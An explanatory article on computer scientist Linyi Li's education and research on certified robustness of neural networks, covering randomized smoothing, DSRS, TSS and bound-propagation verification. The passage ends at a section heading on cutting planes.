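# Linyi Li: from a doctorate in certified robustness at Illinois to Simon Fraser University

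## Education, advisers and dissertation, 2014 to 2023

Linyi Li is a computer scientist who works on certified methods, which prove that a neural network will behave correctly under a stated range of conditions. He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, received his doctorate from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2023, and has been an assistant professor at Simon Fraser University in Canada since August 2024. Most of his research concerns image classifiers, but his dissertation extends the same kind of proof to other systems and to trustworthiness, his term for robustness, fairness, numerical reliability and similar properties.

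The demand for such proofs comes from a weakness that researchers have known about since around 2013. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a neural network gets it wrong. For example, a little carefully chosen noise can make a network label a photograph of a cat as a dog. Such attacks almost always succeed against a network with ordinary training. In his dissertation, *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, Li (2023) gives examples from driving, where a rotated camera or tiny stickers on a road sign can mislead an autonomous car's vision system. Researchers responded with defences and tested them against the attacks available at the time. But a defence may pass such a test only because the attack is too weak, and stronger attacks later broke many of them. In *SoK*, a survey that Linyi Li wrote with his two doctoral advisers, Li,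 Xie and Li (2020) call this an everlasting competition and give it as the reason for wanting guarantees.

Certification means computing a proof that a property holds for every case in a stated set. Take a colour photograph of a cat, 32 pixels on each side, which a computer stores as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose an attacker may shift each number by at most 8/255, or eight brightness steps out of 255. This limit is the perturbation radius, here in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any one pixel; the ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance over all the pixels together. Each number then has up to 17 possible settings, so the attacker can choose among as many as 17^3072 pictures, and nobody can test them all. The network, however, gives every class a confidence score and picks the highest, so it is enough to study the margin between two scores:

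minimum of [score for cat − score for dog], over all pictures within the radius.

If this minimum is above zero for dog and for every other class, no picture in the set can change the answer. Most methods compute a number that the minimum cannot fall below, rather than the exact minimum. If that number is positive, it proves that the minimum is too.

If the number is negative, there may be an adversarial example within the radius, or the network may be safe there and the bound too loose to show it. Li points out that a program that refused to certify anything would never make a false claim but would be useless. Researchers therefore care about tightness, which is how close a proved guarantee comes to the network's true robustness. Certified training addresses the same problem by training a network so that stronger guarantees can be proved about it.

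Methods are usually compared by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that the method proves will stay correctly classified throughout the radius. This is a lower bound on the network's true accuracy under attack, while accuracy measured against real attacks is an upper bound. In the slides for their talk on *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li compared the best results of each kind as of early 2023. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the best certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 0.3 was 94.02%, and the best accuracy under existing attacks was 96.34%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the figures at radius 8/255 were 40.39% and 71.29%. The gap in each pair shows roughly how much accuracy a designer had to give up at the time to get a proof, but it doesn't measure how loose any single method is, because the two figures belong to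 different networks.

### From software testing to certification

Li worked in software engineering before he turned to certified robustness. He entered Tsinghua in August 2014 and from November 2015 worked with Xiaoying Bai on automatically testing web interfaces, which let one program call another over the internet. Two papers on testing cloud services appeared in 2017, and his 2018 bachelor's thesis was about generating interface tests from a model of the interface.

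Li first worked on neural networks in the summer of 2017, which he spent with Matt Fredrikson at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. According to his curriculum vitae, he worked on explaining the decisions of image networks and developed an automatic way to identify the lesions that matter in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The work led to a 2018 paper with Klas Leino, Shayak Sen, Anupam Datta and Fredrikson.

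In the acknowledgments of his dissertation, Li writes that a visit to Zico Kolter's office in 2018 "planted my interest in neural network robustness certification". Kolter, also at Carnegie Mellon, published a method that year with Eric Wong for training networks with provable bounds. In 2019 Kolter, Jeremy Cohen and Elan Rosenfeld derived a tight guarantee for randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an input with random noise added, takes a majority vote and derives a guarantee from the vote shares. Li's work later built on both. Carnegie Mellon, Illinois and Wisconsin-Madison offered Li doctoral places, and he went to Illinois in August 2018.

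His adviser there was Bo Li, who works on machine learning, security and privacy and joined the computer science faculty that same year (University of Illinois, 2022). His co-adviser was Tao Xie, later at Peking University, with whom he also continued his earlier line of work. In 2020 they and colleagues published a pipeline that groups plain-language test instructions and turns them into runnable tests. The messaging service WeChat used the pipeline. Linyi Li describes himself as "completely new" to trustworthy machine learning when he arrived, and mentions dozens of rejected submissions over the five years.

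Li's summer internships had little to do with certification. In 2019, at Microsoft in Redmond, he worked under Neel Sundaresan and built a search engine for code changes and programmers' comments on them. In 2021 he worked remotely for Fujitsu's American laboratory with Mukul Prasad on programs that learn from human-written machine-learning pipelines to write new ones. This work became SapientML, a 2022 paper. He spent the summer of 2022 at Microsoft Research New England with Adam Kalai, fine-tuning large language models to write code.

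### The survey of certified robustness

*SoK* is short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security. Li, Xie and Bo Li first posted theirs in September 2020 and kept revising it until the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published it in 2023. They believed it was the first systematic taxonomy of certified methods for neural networks.

The taxonomy first divides certification methods into complete ones, whose refusal to certify an input guarantees that an adversarial example exists within the radius, and incomplete ones, which offer no such guarantee. It then separates deterministic methods, which never certify an input that has an adversarial example, from probabilistic ones, which may do so with a small preset probability such as 0.1%. The authors knew of no method that was both complete and probabilistic. The lower levels sort methods by technique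 and by the kind of network they can handle.

People often do without complete certification because it can take too much computation. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit is in one of two states, so the number of combinations doubles with every unit, and in the worst case an exact method may have to go through them all. The problem is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for all cases probably doesn't exist. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method would reach. Li and colleagues call the resulting conflict the trade-off between scalability and tightness, and it recurs in nearly all of Linyi Li's later work.

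Verification works better in practice than the theory suggests. The best complete methods use branch and bound. They first compute a quick bound, and if it is inconclusive, they split the problem on the state of one unit and try again on each half. By 2022 these methods could handle networks of about 100,000 units within minutes if the networks had been trained to suit them, and about 10,000 units in roughly six layers if not.

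Incomplete methods need less computation and replace each ReLU unit with straight-line limits. Solving these limits together as one linear program took hours or days for a single CIFAR-10 image, and still gave a radius between 1.5 and 5 times smaller than complete methods did. Bound propagation is faster because it carries upper and lower limits on values through the network layer by layer. Its simplest version takes about as much computation as running the network a few times, but it gives no useful guarantees for an ordinary network.

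All of these are white-box methods, which analyse a network's internal structure. Randomized smoothing is a black-box method that uses only the network's outputs, which is why it alone could produce guarantees on ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-size photographs. However, the user has to run the network on many noisy copies of the input for every prediction, and the guarantee is weak in the ℓ∞ norm. The best conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ that Li and colleagues report divides the ℓ2 radius by the square root of the number of input values. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 150,528 input values, so an ℓ2 radius of 2.0 shrinks to about 0.005, little more than one brightness step.

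The survey came with a public leaderboard and a toolkit, VeriGauge, that runs more than 20 certification and training methods under the same conditions. Complete methods did best on small networks but were too slow on larger ones, where most of the alternatives to linear bounds certified almost nothing. Networks trained for one certification method often score badly under another, even when they may be just as robust. For instance, a network trained to cope with noise suits randomized smoothing, but bound propagation can fail on it. Certified accuracy therefore depends on both the network and the method, so two published figures are hard to compare unless somebody runs both methods on both networks.

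The survey also reports a finding by two other groups that some complete verifiers ignore rounding errors in computer arithmetic, which an attacker can exploit to have a network certified as robust when it is not.

### The dissertation

Li defended his work before a committee of Bo Li, Tao Xie, the security and privacy specialist Carl Gunter, and Kolter, whose office visit had started the work. Li's curriculum vitae dates the end of his doctorate to August 2023, when he began a job at the technology company ByteDance, but the university's record of *Certifiably trustworthy deep learning systems at scale* gives 10 October 2023 as the date of issue and December 2023 as the graduation semester. The University of Illinois' *Linyi Li* page still lists a working title, "Enabling large-scale certifiably trustworthy deep learning systems".

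The survey had dealt mainly with small perturbations of images. In the dissertation Li looks for a definition wide enough to cover quite different kinds of failure, and builds it from three components:

- A threat model R assigns to each radius r a set R(r) of states that the system f might face. A larger radius can only enlarge the set.
- A property p(f, s) is either true or false of the system in a given state s.
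- A certification approach A takes f, R, p and r, and may answer True only if p(f, s) holds for every s in R(r). A probabilistic approach may be wrong with a small probability α.

At a confidence level of 99.9%, the claim still covers all the pictures within the radius, not just 99.9% of them. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that unlucky random sampling led the method to certify an input it should have refused.

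Because the definition is abstract, a "state" can be something other than an image. For an agent that learns by trial and error, it can be a sequence of falsified observations. If the attacker tampers with training data, each state is a whole dataset, and the radius is the number of records added or removed, with a replacement counting as two. For fairness, a state is a population of people. Numerical reliability needs no radius, because the states are all valid inputs and weights.

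Li's dissertation has five parts: an introduction with a taxonomy, robustness to small perturbations, robustness to other changes, properties beyond robustness, and an outlook. The middle three parts present nine methods, all of which he had already published with others.

| Method | What it provides | Access to the network | Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustra | Certified training against ℓ∞ perturbations | White-box | IJCAI 2019 |
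| TSS | Guarantees against rotation, scaling, brightness changes and the like | Black-box | CCS 2021 |
| DRT | Certified training for groups of networks that vote | Black-box | ICLR 2022 |
| CROP | Guarantees for a learning agent with falsified observations | Black-box | ICLR 2022 |
| COPA | Guarantees for a learning agent with falsified training data | Black-box | ICLR 2022 |
| DSRS | Tighter guarantees from randomized smoothing | Black-box | ICML 2022 |
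| GCP-CROWN | Tighter bound propagation | White-box | NeurIPS 2022 |
| CertFair | A limit on error over a fair population | Black-box | NeurIPS 2022 |
| RANUM | Proof that a network cannot produce invalid numbers | White-box | ICSE 2023 |

Robustra, the earliest, is an example of certified training. Adversarial examples that fool one network tend to fool others, so Li and Zexuan Zhong, with both advisers, trained two networks side by side and computed the worst case for one using only the perturbations that fooled, or nearly fooled, the other. This left a smaller region to optimise over. Testing still covered the full radius. On MNIST at ℓ∞ radius 0.3, certified accuracy rose from 75.81% for the best earlier network to 83.09%. The gain on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was smaller, from 22.40% to 25.13%, and on the largest of the three network designs Robustra did slightly worse than its predecessor.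 Li acknowledged that he had no theoretical explanation for why the restriction helps.

With DRT, Li and Zhuolin Yang applied a similar idea to groups of networks that vote. They proved that such a group is certifiably robust when its members are confident and their gradients point in different directions, and they trained networks for both properties. A network's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input would affect it most. DRT reached a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 2.0, the highest at that radius on the survey's August 2022 leaderboard. By the time Li finished the dissertation, the record had risen to 42.2%.

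CROP and COPA certify learning agents against different attacks. In CROP, Fan Wu, Li and colleagues certify either that the agent's next action will not change or that its total reward will not fall below a certain level, however an attacker perturbs the agent's observations within the radius. COPA deals with an attacker who supplies part of the training data. The designer splits the data into separate groups, trains one agent on each and lets the agents vote, so a bad record can corrupt only the agent whose group contains it. The vote count then shows how many bad records the training data can contain without changing the decision.

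CertFair is furthest from the original problem. Mintong Kang, Li and colleagues consider every population that is close to the training data and perfectly fair, meaning that the outcome to be predicted is equally common in each protected group. They compute an upper limit on the network's average error that holds for all of these populations, by dividing each one into subgroups and bounding the error in each subgroup separately. The paper's title refers aptly to "some" distributional fairness, since the proof does not cover other definitions of fairness.

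Li notes in the final chapter that a similar reservation applies to the whole collection. An attacker may go outside the threat model, so even a flawless proof gives only relatively strong assurance. According to the abstract, the systems covered have up to millions of parameters, which was an advance on most earlier certified work but tiny compared with the language models of 2023.

### Co-authors and awards

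Other researchers publish under the name Linyi Li, and Li's homepage is the safest guide to which papers are his. Bo Li co-wrote most of his papers from the doctoral years. Linyi Li's most frequent collaborator outside Illinois was Ce Zhang. Ce Zhang and Maurice Weber worked with him on TSS and on a 2022 method that bounds how far a model's performance can drop on data unlike its training data. He worked on GCP-CROWN with Kolter and the paper's joint first authors, Huan Zhang, Shiqi Wang and Kaidi Xu, and on RANUM with Yuhao Zhang, Luyao Ren, Yingfei Xiong and Xie.

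In two 2021 papers, one with Huichen Li and the other with Jiawei Zhang as joint first author, Li also studied how an attacker can fool a neural network while seeing only its outputs. The attacker has to estimate from repeated queries how to change an image to fool the network. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that making this estimate on a suitably scaled-down version of the image takes fewer queries.

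Li helped to supervise four undergraduates, including Zhang, Kang and Wenda Chu. Chu led the extension of TSS to point clouds, the three-dimensional scans that self-driving cars use. For twists of up to 20 degrees, the extension reached a certified accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 20.3% for the earlier method, although its guarantee is probabilistic and the earlier one was deterministic.

Li's first award at Illinois was the Wing Kai Cheng Fellowship in 2018. Tsinghua had named him one of its 301 outstanding graduates, out of 3,555, that same year. Near the end of his doctorate, in 2022, he was one of 13 finalists worldwide for the Two Sigma PhD Fellowship and one of 44 in North America for the Qualcomm Innovation Fellowship. He also received one of two Rising Star awards from AdvML, a workshop on adversarial machine learning, and was one of 32 Rising Stars in Data Science at the University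 of Chicago. The Chicago programme supports data scientists who are about to move into a research or faculty post, according to the university's *Rising Stars Information Session* (2022).

The sizes of these groups come from his curriculum vitae. The University of Chicago's page on Li confirms his place in its own programme and lists the other four honours without numbers. The figure of two for the AdvML prize is at least consistent with the workshop's practice, since AdvML (2021) announced two such awards for the previous year. The prize's date is less certain, because Bo Li's group page at the University of Illinois lists the news under December 2021, while Linyi Li dates the award to August 2022 and lists a talk at the workshop that month. His dates fit AdvML's *Call for Papers* (2022), which scheduled talks and prizes for 15 August.

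## Guarantees from random noise: DSRS and TSS

DSRS and TSS, two of the methods in Li's dissertation, extend randomized smoothing. DSRS gives a larger guarantee for the same amount of computation, and TSS covers changes such as rotation that ordinary smoothing can't handle.

### Randomized smoothing and its radius

The standard version is the one that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved tight. For a photograph of a cat, it works as follows:

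1. Make many copies of the photograph and add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value. The standard deviation of the noise is σ.
2. Run the network on each copy and count the labels. The label with the most votes is the answer.
3. From the count, compute a number p such that, with 99.9% confidence, the winning label's true probability under noise is at least p.
4. If p is above one half, certify the ℓ2 radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise decline to certify.

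Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a share p of the area under the standard bell curve lies to the left of Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5, a bound of p = 0.80 gives a radius of 0.5 × 0.84, or about 0.42, and p = 0.99 gives 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. An attacker limited to a radius of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness steps or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

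The formula comes from a worst-case argument. When an attacker adds a change δ to the photograph, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. All the designer knows is that the network labels at least a share p of the original cloud "cat". Many different networks fit that description, and the worst of them has all its mistakes on the side towards which the attacker pushes. Cohen and colleagues showed that this network divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the move, its share of "cat" votes is

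Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). If p = 0.80 and σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.2 can reduce the vote to 67% at worst, and a change of length 0.42 can reduce it to 50%. The real network must do at least as well. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, since the network with the flat boundary would be a counterexample.

The guarantee requires running the network many times. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to estimate p, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. The method also has a 0.1% chance of error on each picture. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the certified radius is just under 4σ. Stronger noise raises that limit but also obscures the picture, so ordinary accuracy on ImageNet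 fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.00. The best certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0.

### DSRS and the curse of dimensionality

The radius formula does not contain d, the number of input values. In practice, vote shares are similar for small and large images, so the ℓ2 radii are too. But converting them to ℓ∞ radii divides them by √d, which is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet, so the ℓ∞ guarantee weakens as images get larger.

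Cohen and colleagues had pointed out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise, so σ might grow with resolution. They also suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms. Three papers cast doubt on both ideas. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that if noise is to guarantee a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every possible base network, its variance must grow in proportion to d for nearly all pixels, until the noise hides the image. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved for a wide class of noise distributions that the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks like 1/√d, no better than with plain Gaussian noise. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, reached a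 similar limit for any method that works "with only label statistics under random input perturbations".

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), or DSRS, still takes the vote under one noise distribution, P, but also measures how often the network is right under another, Q. Suppose the network is right on 60% of copies under P. Its mistakes could lie anywhere, including very close to the photograph on the attacker's side. If Q produces only short noise and the network is right on nearly all of those copies, the mistakes must lie further out. This rules out the network with the flat boundary, which would cut through the region near the photograph. The worst network that fits both measurements is therefore less bad than the worst that fits only the first.

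Li and colleagues stated this as an optimisation problem. Let f(ε) be 1 if the network labels the picture correctly after noise ε, and 0 if it does not. For a given attack δ, they computed

minimum of E_P[f(ε + δ)], subject to E_P[f(ε)] = P_A and E_Q[f(ε)] = Q_A,

where E denotes an average over the noise, and P_A and Q_A are the two measured probabilities. If the minimum is above one half for every δ within a radius, the vote cannot change there. The problem has infinitely many unknowns, one for each possible noise, but Li and colleagues proved that an equivalent problem has just two, which a computer can find by binary search. Since P_A and Q_A are estimates, the algorithm uses the least favourable pair within their confidence intervals. The time for this calculation hardly depends on the size of the network.

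In principle one extra distribution is enough to reach perfect tightness. For a problem with two classes, Li and colleagues proved that DSRS finds the exact robust radius of the vote if Q covers precisely the region where the network gives one of the labels. But finding that region in a real network is about as hard as the original problem. Their main theorem therefore uses a weaker condition, which they call concentration:

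- The network is right on all noise of length up to T, apart from exceptions of probability zero. T is the length below which a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise falls.
- P is a generalized Gaussian, with density proportional to ‖ε‖₂^(−2k) exp(−‖ε‖₂²/2σ′²), where k lies between d/2 − 15 and d/2 and σ′ keeps the typical noise length the same as for ordinary Gaussian noise. Q is the same distribution cut off at T.
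- The dimension d is sufficiently large.

Under these conditions, DSRS certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.02σ for images of any size. At σ = 0.5 this is 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps. No method could make the ℓ2 radius grow faster than √d on images, because pixel values have a fixed range.

The proof depends on the unusual noise. In high dimensions, ordinary Gaussian noise almost always has a length very close to σ√d, so the noisy copies form a thin shell around the picture. Generalized Gaussian noise varies much more in length. Li and colleagues also proved that without this noise, or with k too far from d/2, no certification method can achieve growth proportional to √d.

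In the experiments, DSRS split the usual 100,000 copies between the two distributions, so any gain came without extra runs of the network. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 pictures per data set and three ways of training the base network. The table gives certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 2.0, first for ordinary certification from P alone and then for DSRS.

| Data set | Training with noise only | Consistency training | SmoothMix training |
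|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5% → 34.1% | 35.6% → 41.9% | 40.2% → 46.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.1% → 6.4% | 13.8% → 15.3% | 13.9% → 16.1% |
| ImageNet | 13.7% → 18.7% | 19.1% → 22.6% | 10.1% → 12.1% |

The gains are consistent but modest, and they don't grow with √d. MNIST, which has the smallest images, gained most. One reason is sampling. Even if the network classifies all 50,000 samples from Q correctly, that only shows that the true probability is above about 0.9998, whereas the theorem needs it to be 1. In simulations by Li and colleagues, such small uncertainties soon flattened the growth. Another reason is training. On an ImageNet network trained for ordinary Gaussian noise but smoothed with the generalized kind, DSRS roughly doubled the radius. Networks trained with the generalized noise had higher certified accuracy, but DSRS added less. Li and colleagues also acknowledged that the best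 existing combination, plain Gaussian noise with strong training and ordinary certification, did as well as DSRS or slightly better.

Li writes in his *Research Statement* that the result "refutes the common belief" that black-box certification is intrinsically loose, and he repeats the claim in his dissertation. This is fair as a statement about what is mathematically possible, because DSRS is black-box and one valid exception refutes the view that every black-box method must fail in high dimensions. But the theorems of 2020 remain true. Blum and colleagues asked for noise that works for every base network, while DSRS requires a network with the concentration property. The limit found by Yang and colleagues applies to what can be proved from the usual vote statistics, and DSRS adds a statistic from a different distribution. Li's theorem shows a way around the barrier for networks that meet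 its conditions, but it does not establish that real networks meet them. The abstract of the 2022 paper makes a weaker claim than the later statements, saying that DSRS "may be able to break the curse of dimensionality". The evidence for concentration was a set of ImageNet pictures on which a well-trained network made almost no mistakes under short noise.

A follow-up that Li co-wrote, *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (Shu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), gives more reason for caution. It varied the exponent η in the noise density, which is 2 in the original DSRS. In theory, if a network satisfies concentration perfectly, exponents below 2 are better and mostly give a better constant than 0.02. On real networks, certified accuracy instead rose with the exponent, because the networks did not fully meet the condition. With η = 8, accuracy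 on ImageNet rose from 2.2% to 8.6% at radius 3.25, the largest gain in the study, and from 18.8% to 20.7% at radius 2.0.

But plain Gaussian noise did better still when Shu and colleagues used it with DSRS on the same networks, reaching 10.1% and 21.5% at those radii. They concluded that its performance was probably the limit that the other distributions were approaching. Gaussian noise therefore works better in practice than the noise the √d theorem requires. Researchers have also tried other ways around the problem. For instance, *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes splitting each picture into two smaller ones and smoothing them separately.

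### TSS and changes to the whole picture

Rotating a photograph of a car by 10 degrees changes nearly every pixel, but the picture still shows a car. The ℓ2 distance between the two pictures is far beyond any radius that pixel noise can certify. The same is true of scaling, blurring or changing the overall brightness. These changes are also effective attacks. Brightness shifts of up to 40% reduced the accuracy of an undefended ImageNet network from 74.4% to 18.4%.

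However, the attacker has little freedom, since rotating a picture only involves choosing one number, the angle. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) used this to develop Transformation-Specific Smoothing, which adds noise to the transformation's parameter instead of the pixels. Li and Maurice Weber were joint first authors of the version published in 2021.

Brightness is the simplest case. The user makes many copies of the picture, shifts the brightness of each by a random amount and takes a vote. If an attacker has brightened the picture by b, the random shifts are centred on b instead of zero. The earlier argument about moving clouds therefore applies in one dimension, however many pixels the picture has. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues used brightness noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The radius formula certifies every shift up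 to 0.4 once p exceeds Φ(1), or about 84%.

This works because two brightness shifts in a row amount to one larger shift. Li and colleagues call a transformation φ resolvable if applying it twice is always the same as applying it once with another parameter:

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ),

where γ depends smoothly on α and β. Gaussian blur qualifies, since the squared radii of two blurs add up. So do changes of contrast and, if the computer fills the empty border with a mirror image, sideways or vertical movement. Even all four together are resolvable. The noise need not be Gaussian either. A blur parameter can't be negative, and exponential noise, which is never negative, gave the best certificates for blur on all three data sets.

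Rotation is not resolvable. A rotated pixel usually lands between grid points, so the computer has to interpolate the grid values, and rotating a picture twice by 15 degrees gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30. Scaling has the same problem. Li and colleagues call such transformations differentially resolvable, because one can describe the remaining difference between two versions of the picture as an ordinary change to its pixels.

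For rotations, TSS therefore returns to pixel noise but uses it at many angles. The user rotates the picture to a series of closely spaced angles α₁, …, α_N and computes an ordinary smoothing radius for each. Let R be the smallest of these radii. Every rotation within the range is safe if no picture in it is further than R from the nearest sample:

max over α of min over i of ‖φ(x, α) − φ(x, αᵢ)‖₂ < R.

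The left-hand side is the interpolation error. It involves infinitely many angles, so Li and colleagues derived an upper bound for it. They placed a second, much finer grid of angles between the first ones and measured the squared pixel distance at each point. They then derived a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast that distance can change with the angle, and used it to bound the error at angles between the fine points. With two grids, the network has to run only on the coarse one. For CIFAR-10 there were 556 coarse angles with 200 fine points in each interval, so a single grid of the same precision would have required smoothing at about 111,000 angles. The program also stops drawing noisy copies at an angle as soon as the radius is clearly large enough, and stops processing the picture if any angle fails.

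Li and colleagues tested on 500 ImageNet pictures. The table compares certified accuracy with the accuracy of the TSS network and an ordinary network under the strongest adaptive attack they tried.

| Change allowed to the attacker | Certified accuracy | TSS under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
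| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Movement by up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation, ±30 degrees | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
| Rotation ±30 degrees with brightness ±20% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |

These were the first substantial guarantees against arbitrary attacks of this kind on ImageNet. The best earlier figure for rotation was 16%, and it held only against an attacker who picks angles at random. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy for rotations within 30 degrees was 63.6%, compared with at most 49.37% for other methods.

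The result for brightness is close to ideal. The guarantee is within half a point of the result under attack, and the smoothed network still classified 72.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary one. Accuracy dropped much more with rotation and scaling. The network smoothed for rotation was right on only 46.2% of unaltered pictures, because it also had to handle heavy pixel noise. A user who cared only about known attacks would have done better against scaling alone with no defence. Li and colleagues explained that a single rotation or scaling is too weak to do much harm to an ordinary network. The balance shifts in the defence's favour when the attacker can combine changes, as the last row shows. Certification was also slow, at between 200 and 2,000 seconds per picture for most ImageNet certificates.

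The rotation guarantee also depends on how the user prepares the picture. Corners disappear and reappear as a picture turns, which would make pixel values jump suddenly, so TSS blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits inside the frame.

Li and colleagues also tested the networks on weather effects and other corruptions that their certificates didn't cover. At the highest severity, a TSS network reached 67.4% accuracy on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, compared with 65.6% for AugMix, the leading method without guarantees. On the ImageNet equivalent, it reached 21.9%, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary network and 25.7% for AugMix. Training for certified changes thus seems to give some protection against other changes.

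### Fairness, learning agents and combined sensors

Li also co-developed methods that apply similar worst-case reasoning to other systems, including learning agents. In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) added noise to what an agent observes to smooth its estimates of how much reward each action will bring. If the best action leads by a wide enough margin, no attack within the radius can change the agent's choice. To bound the total reward, they either added noise to a whole run or searched through the actions an attacker could induce at each step. The search gave tighter bounds. They used CROP to compare existing training methods on two Atari games, a driving simulation and a pole-balancing task.

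*COPA* (2022) also takes a vote, but it uses agents trained on separate parts of the data instead of random noise. It offers three ways to combine the agents' decisions, each with one guarantee for single actions and another for total reward. It applies to offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour.

CertFair, the method in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022), computes an upper bound on a network's average error over fair populations using only the mean and variance of the error in each subgroup. The subgroup proportions in a new population are unknown, so CertFair divides their possible values into small intervals, computes a bound for every combination of intervals and keeps the highest.

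The most recent of these extensions, COMMIT, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025. It applies the TSS approach to systems that combine several sensors, as self-driving cars do with cameras and laser scanners, so a rotation or movement affects two different kinds of data at once. According to *COMMIT* (2024), systems that combined sensors were more robust than those with only one, but the size of the advantage depended on how the designers had combined them.

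## Guarantees from computed bounds: GCP-CROWN and RANUM

GCP-CROWN and RANUM compute bounds on the numbers inside a network instead of sampling noisy copies of an input, so their guarantees are deterministic. GCP-CROWN uses the bounds to prove robustness, and RANUM uses them to find network designs that can divide by zero or otherwise produce an invalid number.

### Bound propagation and its slack

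A ReLU unit outputs max(x, 0). Suppose a program knows that the input x lies between −1 and 2. The graph of the output bends at zero, and thousands of such bends make the minimum of a whole network hard to compute. Bound propagation therefore encloses each graph between straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (−1, 0) and (2, 2):

y ≤ (2/3)(x + 1).

The lower bound can be any line y = αx with α between 0 and 1. The upper line is exact at both ends, but at x = 0 it allows an output of 2/3 when the true output is 0. A unit whose input can't change sign is linear over its input range, so it doesn't need these lines. Only the unstable units, which might be on or off, loosen the bounds.

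A tiny network shows the effect. It has one input, x, again between −1 and 2, and its margin between the scores for cat and dog is

m = 1/2 + max(x, 0) − 2 max(x − 1, 0).

The true margin is 1/2 up to x = 0, rises to 3/2 at x = 1 and falls back to 1/2 at x = 2, so the answer is always "cat". To find a lower limit, the program replaces the first unit, which raises the margin, with a lower line. It replaces the second unit, which reduces the margin, with its upper line, (x + 1)/3. The best choice of α is 2/3, which gives

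m ≥ 1/2 + (2/3)x − (2/3)(x + 1) = −1/6.

The program therefore fails to certify a network that is perfectly safe.

Slack grows from layer to layer. If m were the input to another ReLU unit, that unit would always be on, because m never falls below 1/2. But the program computes a range from −1/6 to 11/6 for m, so it must treat the unit as unstable and enclose it in lines too, which adds more slack.

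GCP-CROWN builds on CROWN, which works backwards through a network. CROWN starts with the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, replaces each unstable unit with an upper or lower line according to the sign of its weight, and repeats this until only the pixels remain. The minimum is then easy to find, because each pixel takes one end of its range. Graphics processors do this kind of arithmetic well. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) put the speed-up over a general-purpose solver at two to three orders of magnitude, especially on large networks.

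### Branch and bound

Branch and bound removes the slack by handling cases separately. In the example, the program can split on the state of the first unit. If x is at most 0, both units are off and m is exactly 1/2. If x is at least 0, the first unit passes x on unchanged, and the second unit's input now lies between −1 and 1, which lowers its upper line to x/2. Then m ≥ 1/2 + x − 2(x/2) = 1/2. Since m is positive in both cases, one split completes the proof.

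In a larger network, the program keeps splitting every case whose bound is still negative. If a case still has a negative bound after the program has fixed the state of every unstable unit, that case contains an adversarial example. The method is therefore complete, but thirty unstable units can produce more than a billion cases.

Exact verification is NP-complete because a ReLU network can encode a logical formula. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of problems from this annual competition for verification programs, for which Edoardo Manino turned 100 random formulas into small networks. Each network can give a particular output only if some combination of true and false values satisfies its formula. A verifier that was always fast would therefore also quickly determine whether any formula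 of this kind can be satisfied.

The tightness of the bounds matters a lot in practice, because once the bound for a case turns positive, the program doesn't need to split that case any further.

### Cutting planes in GCP-CROWN

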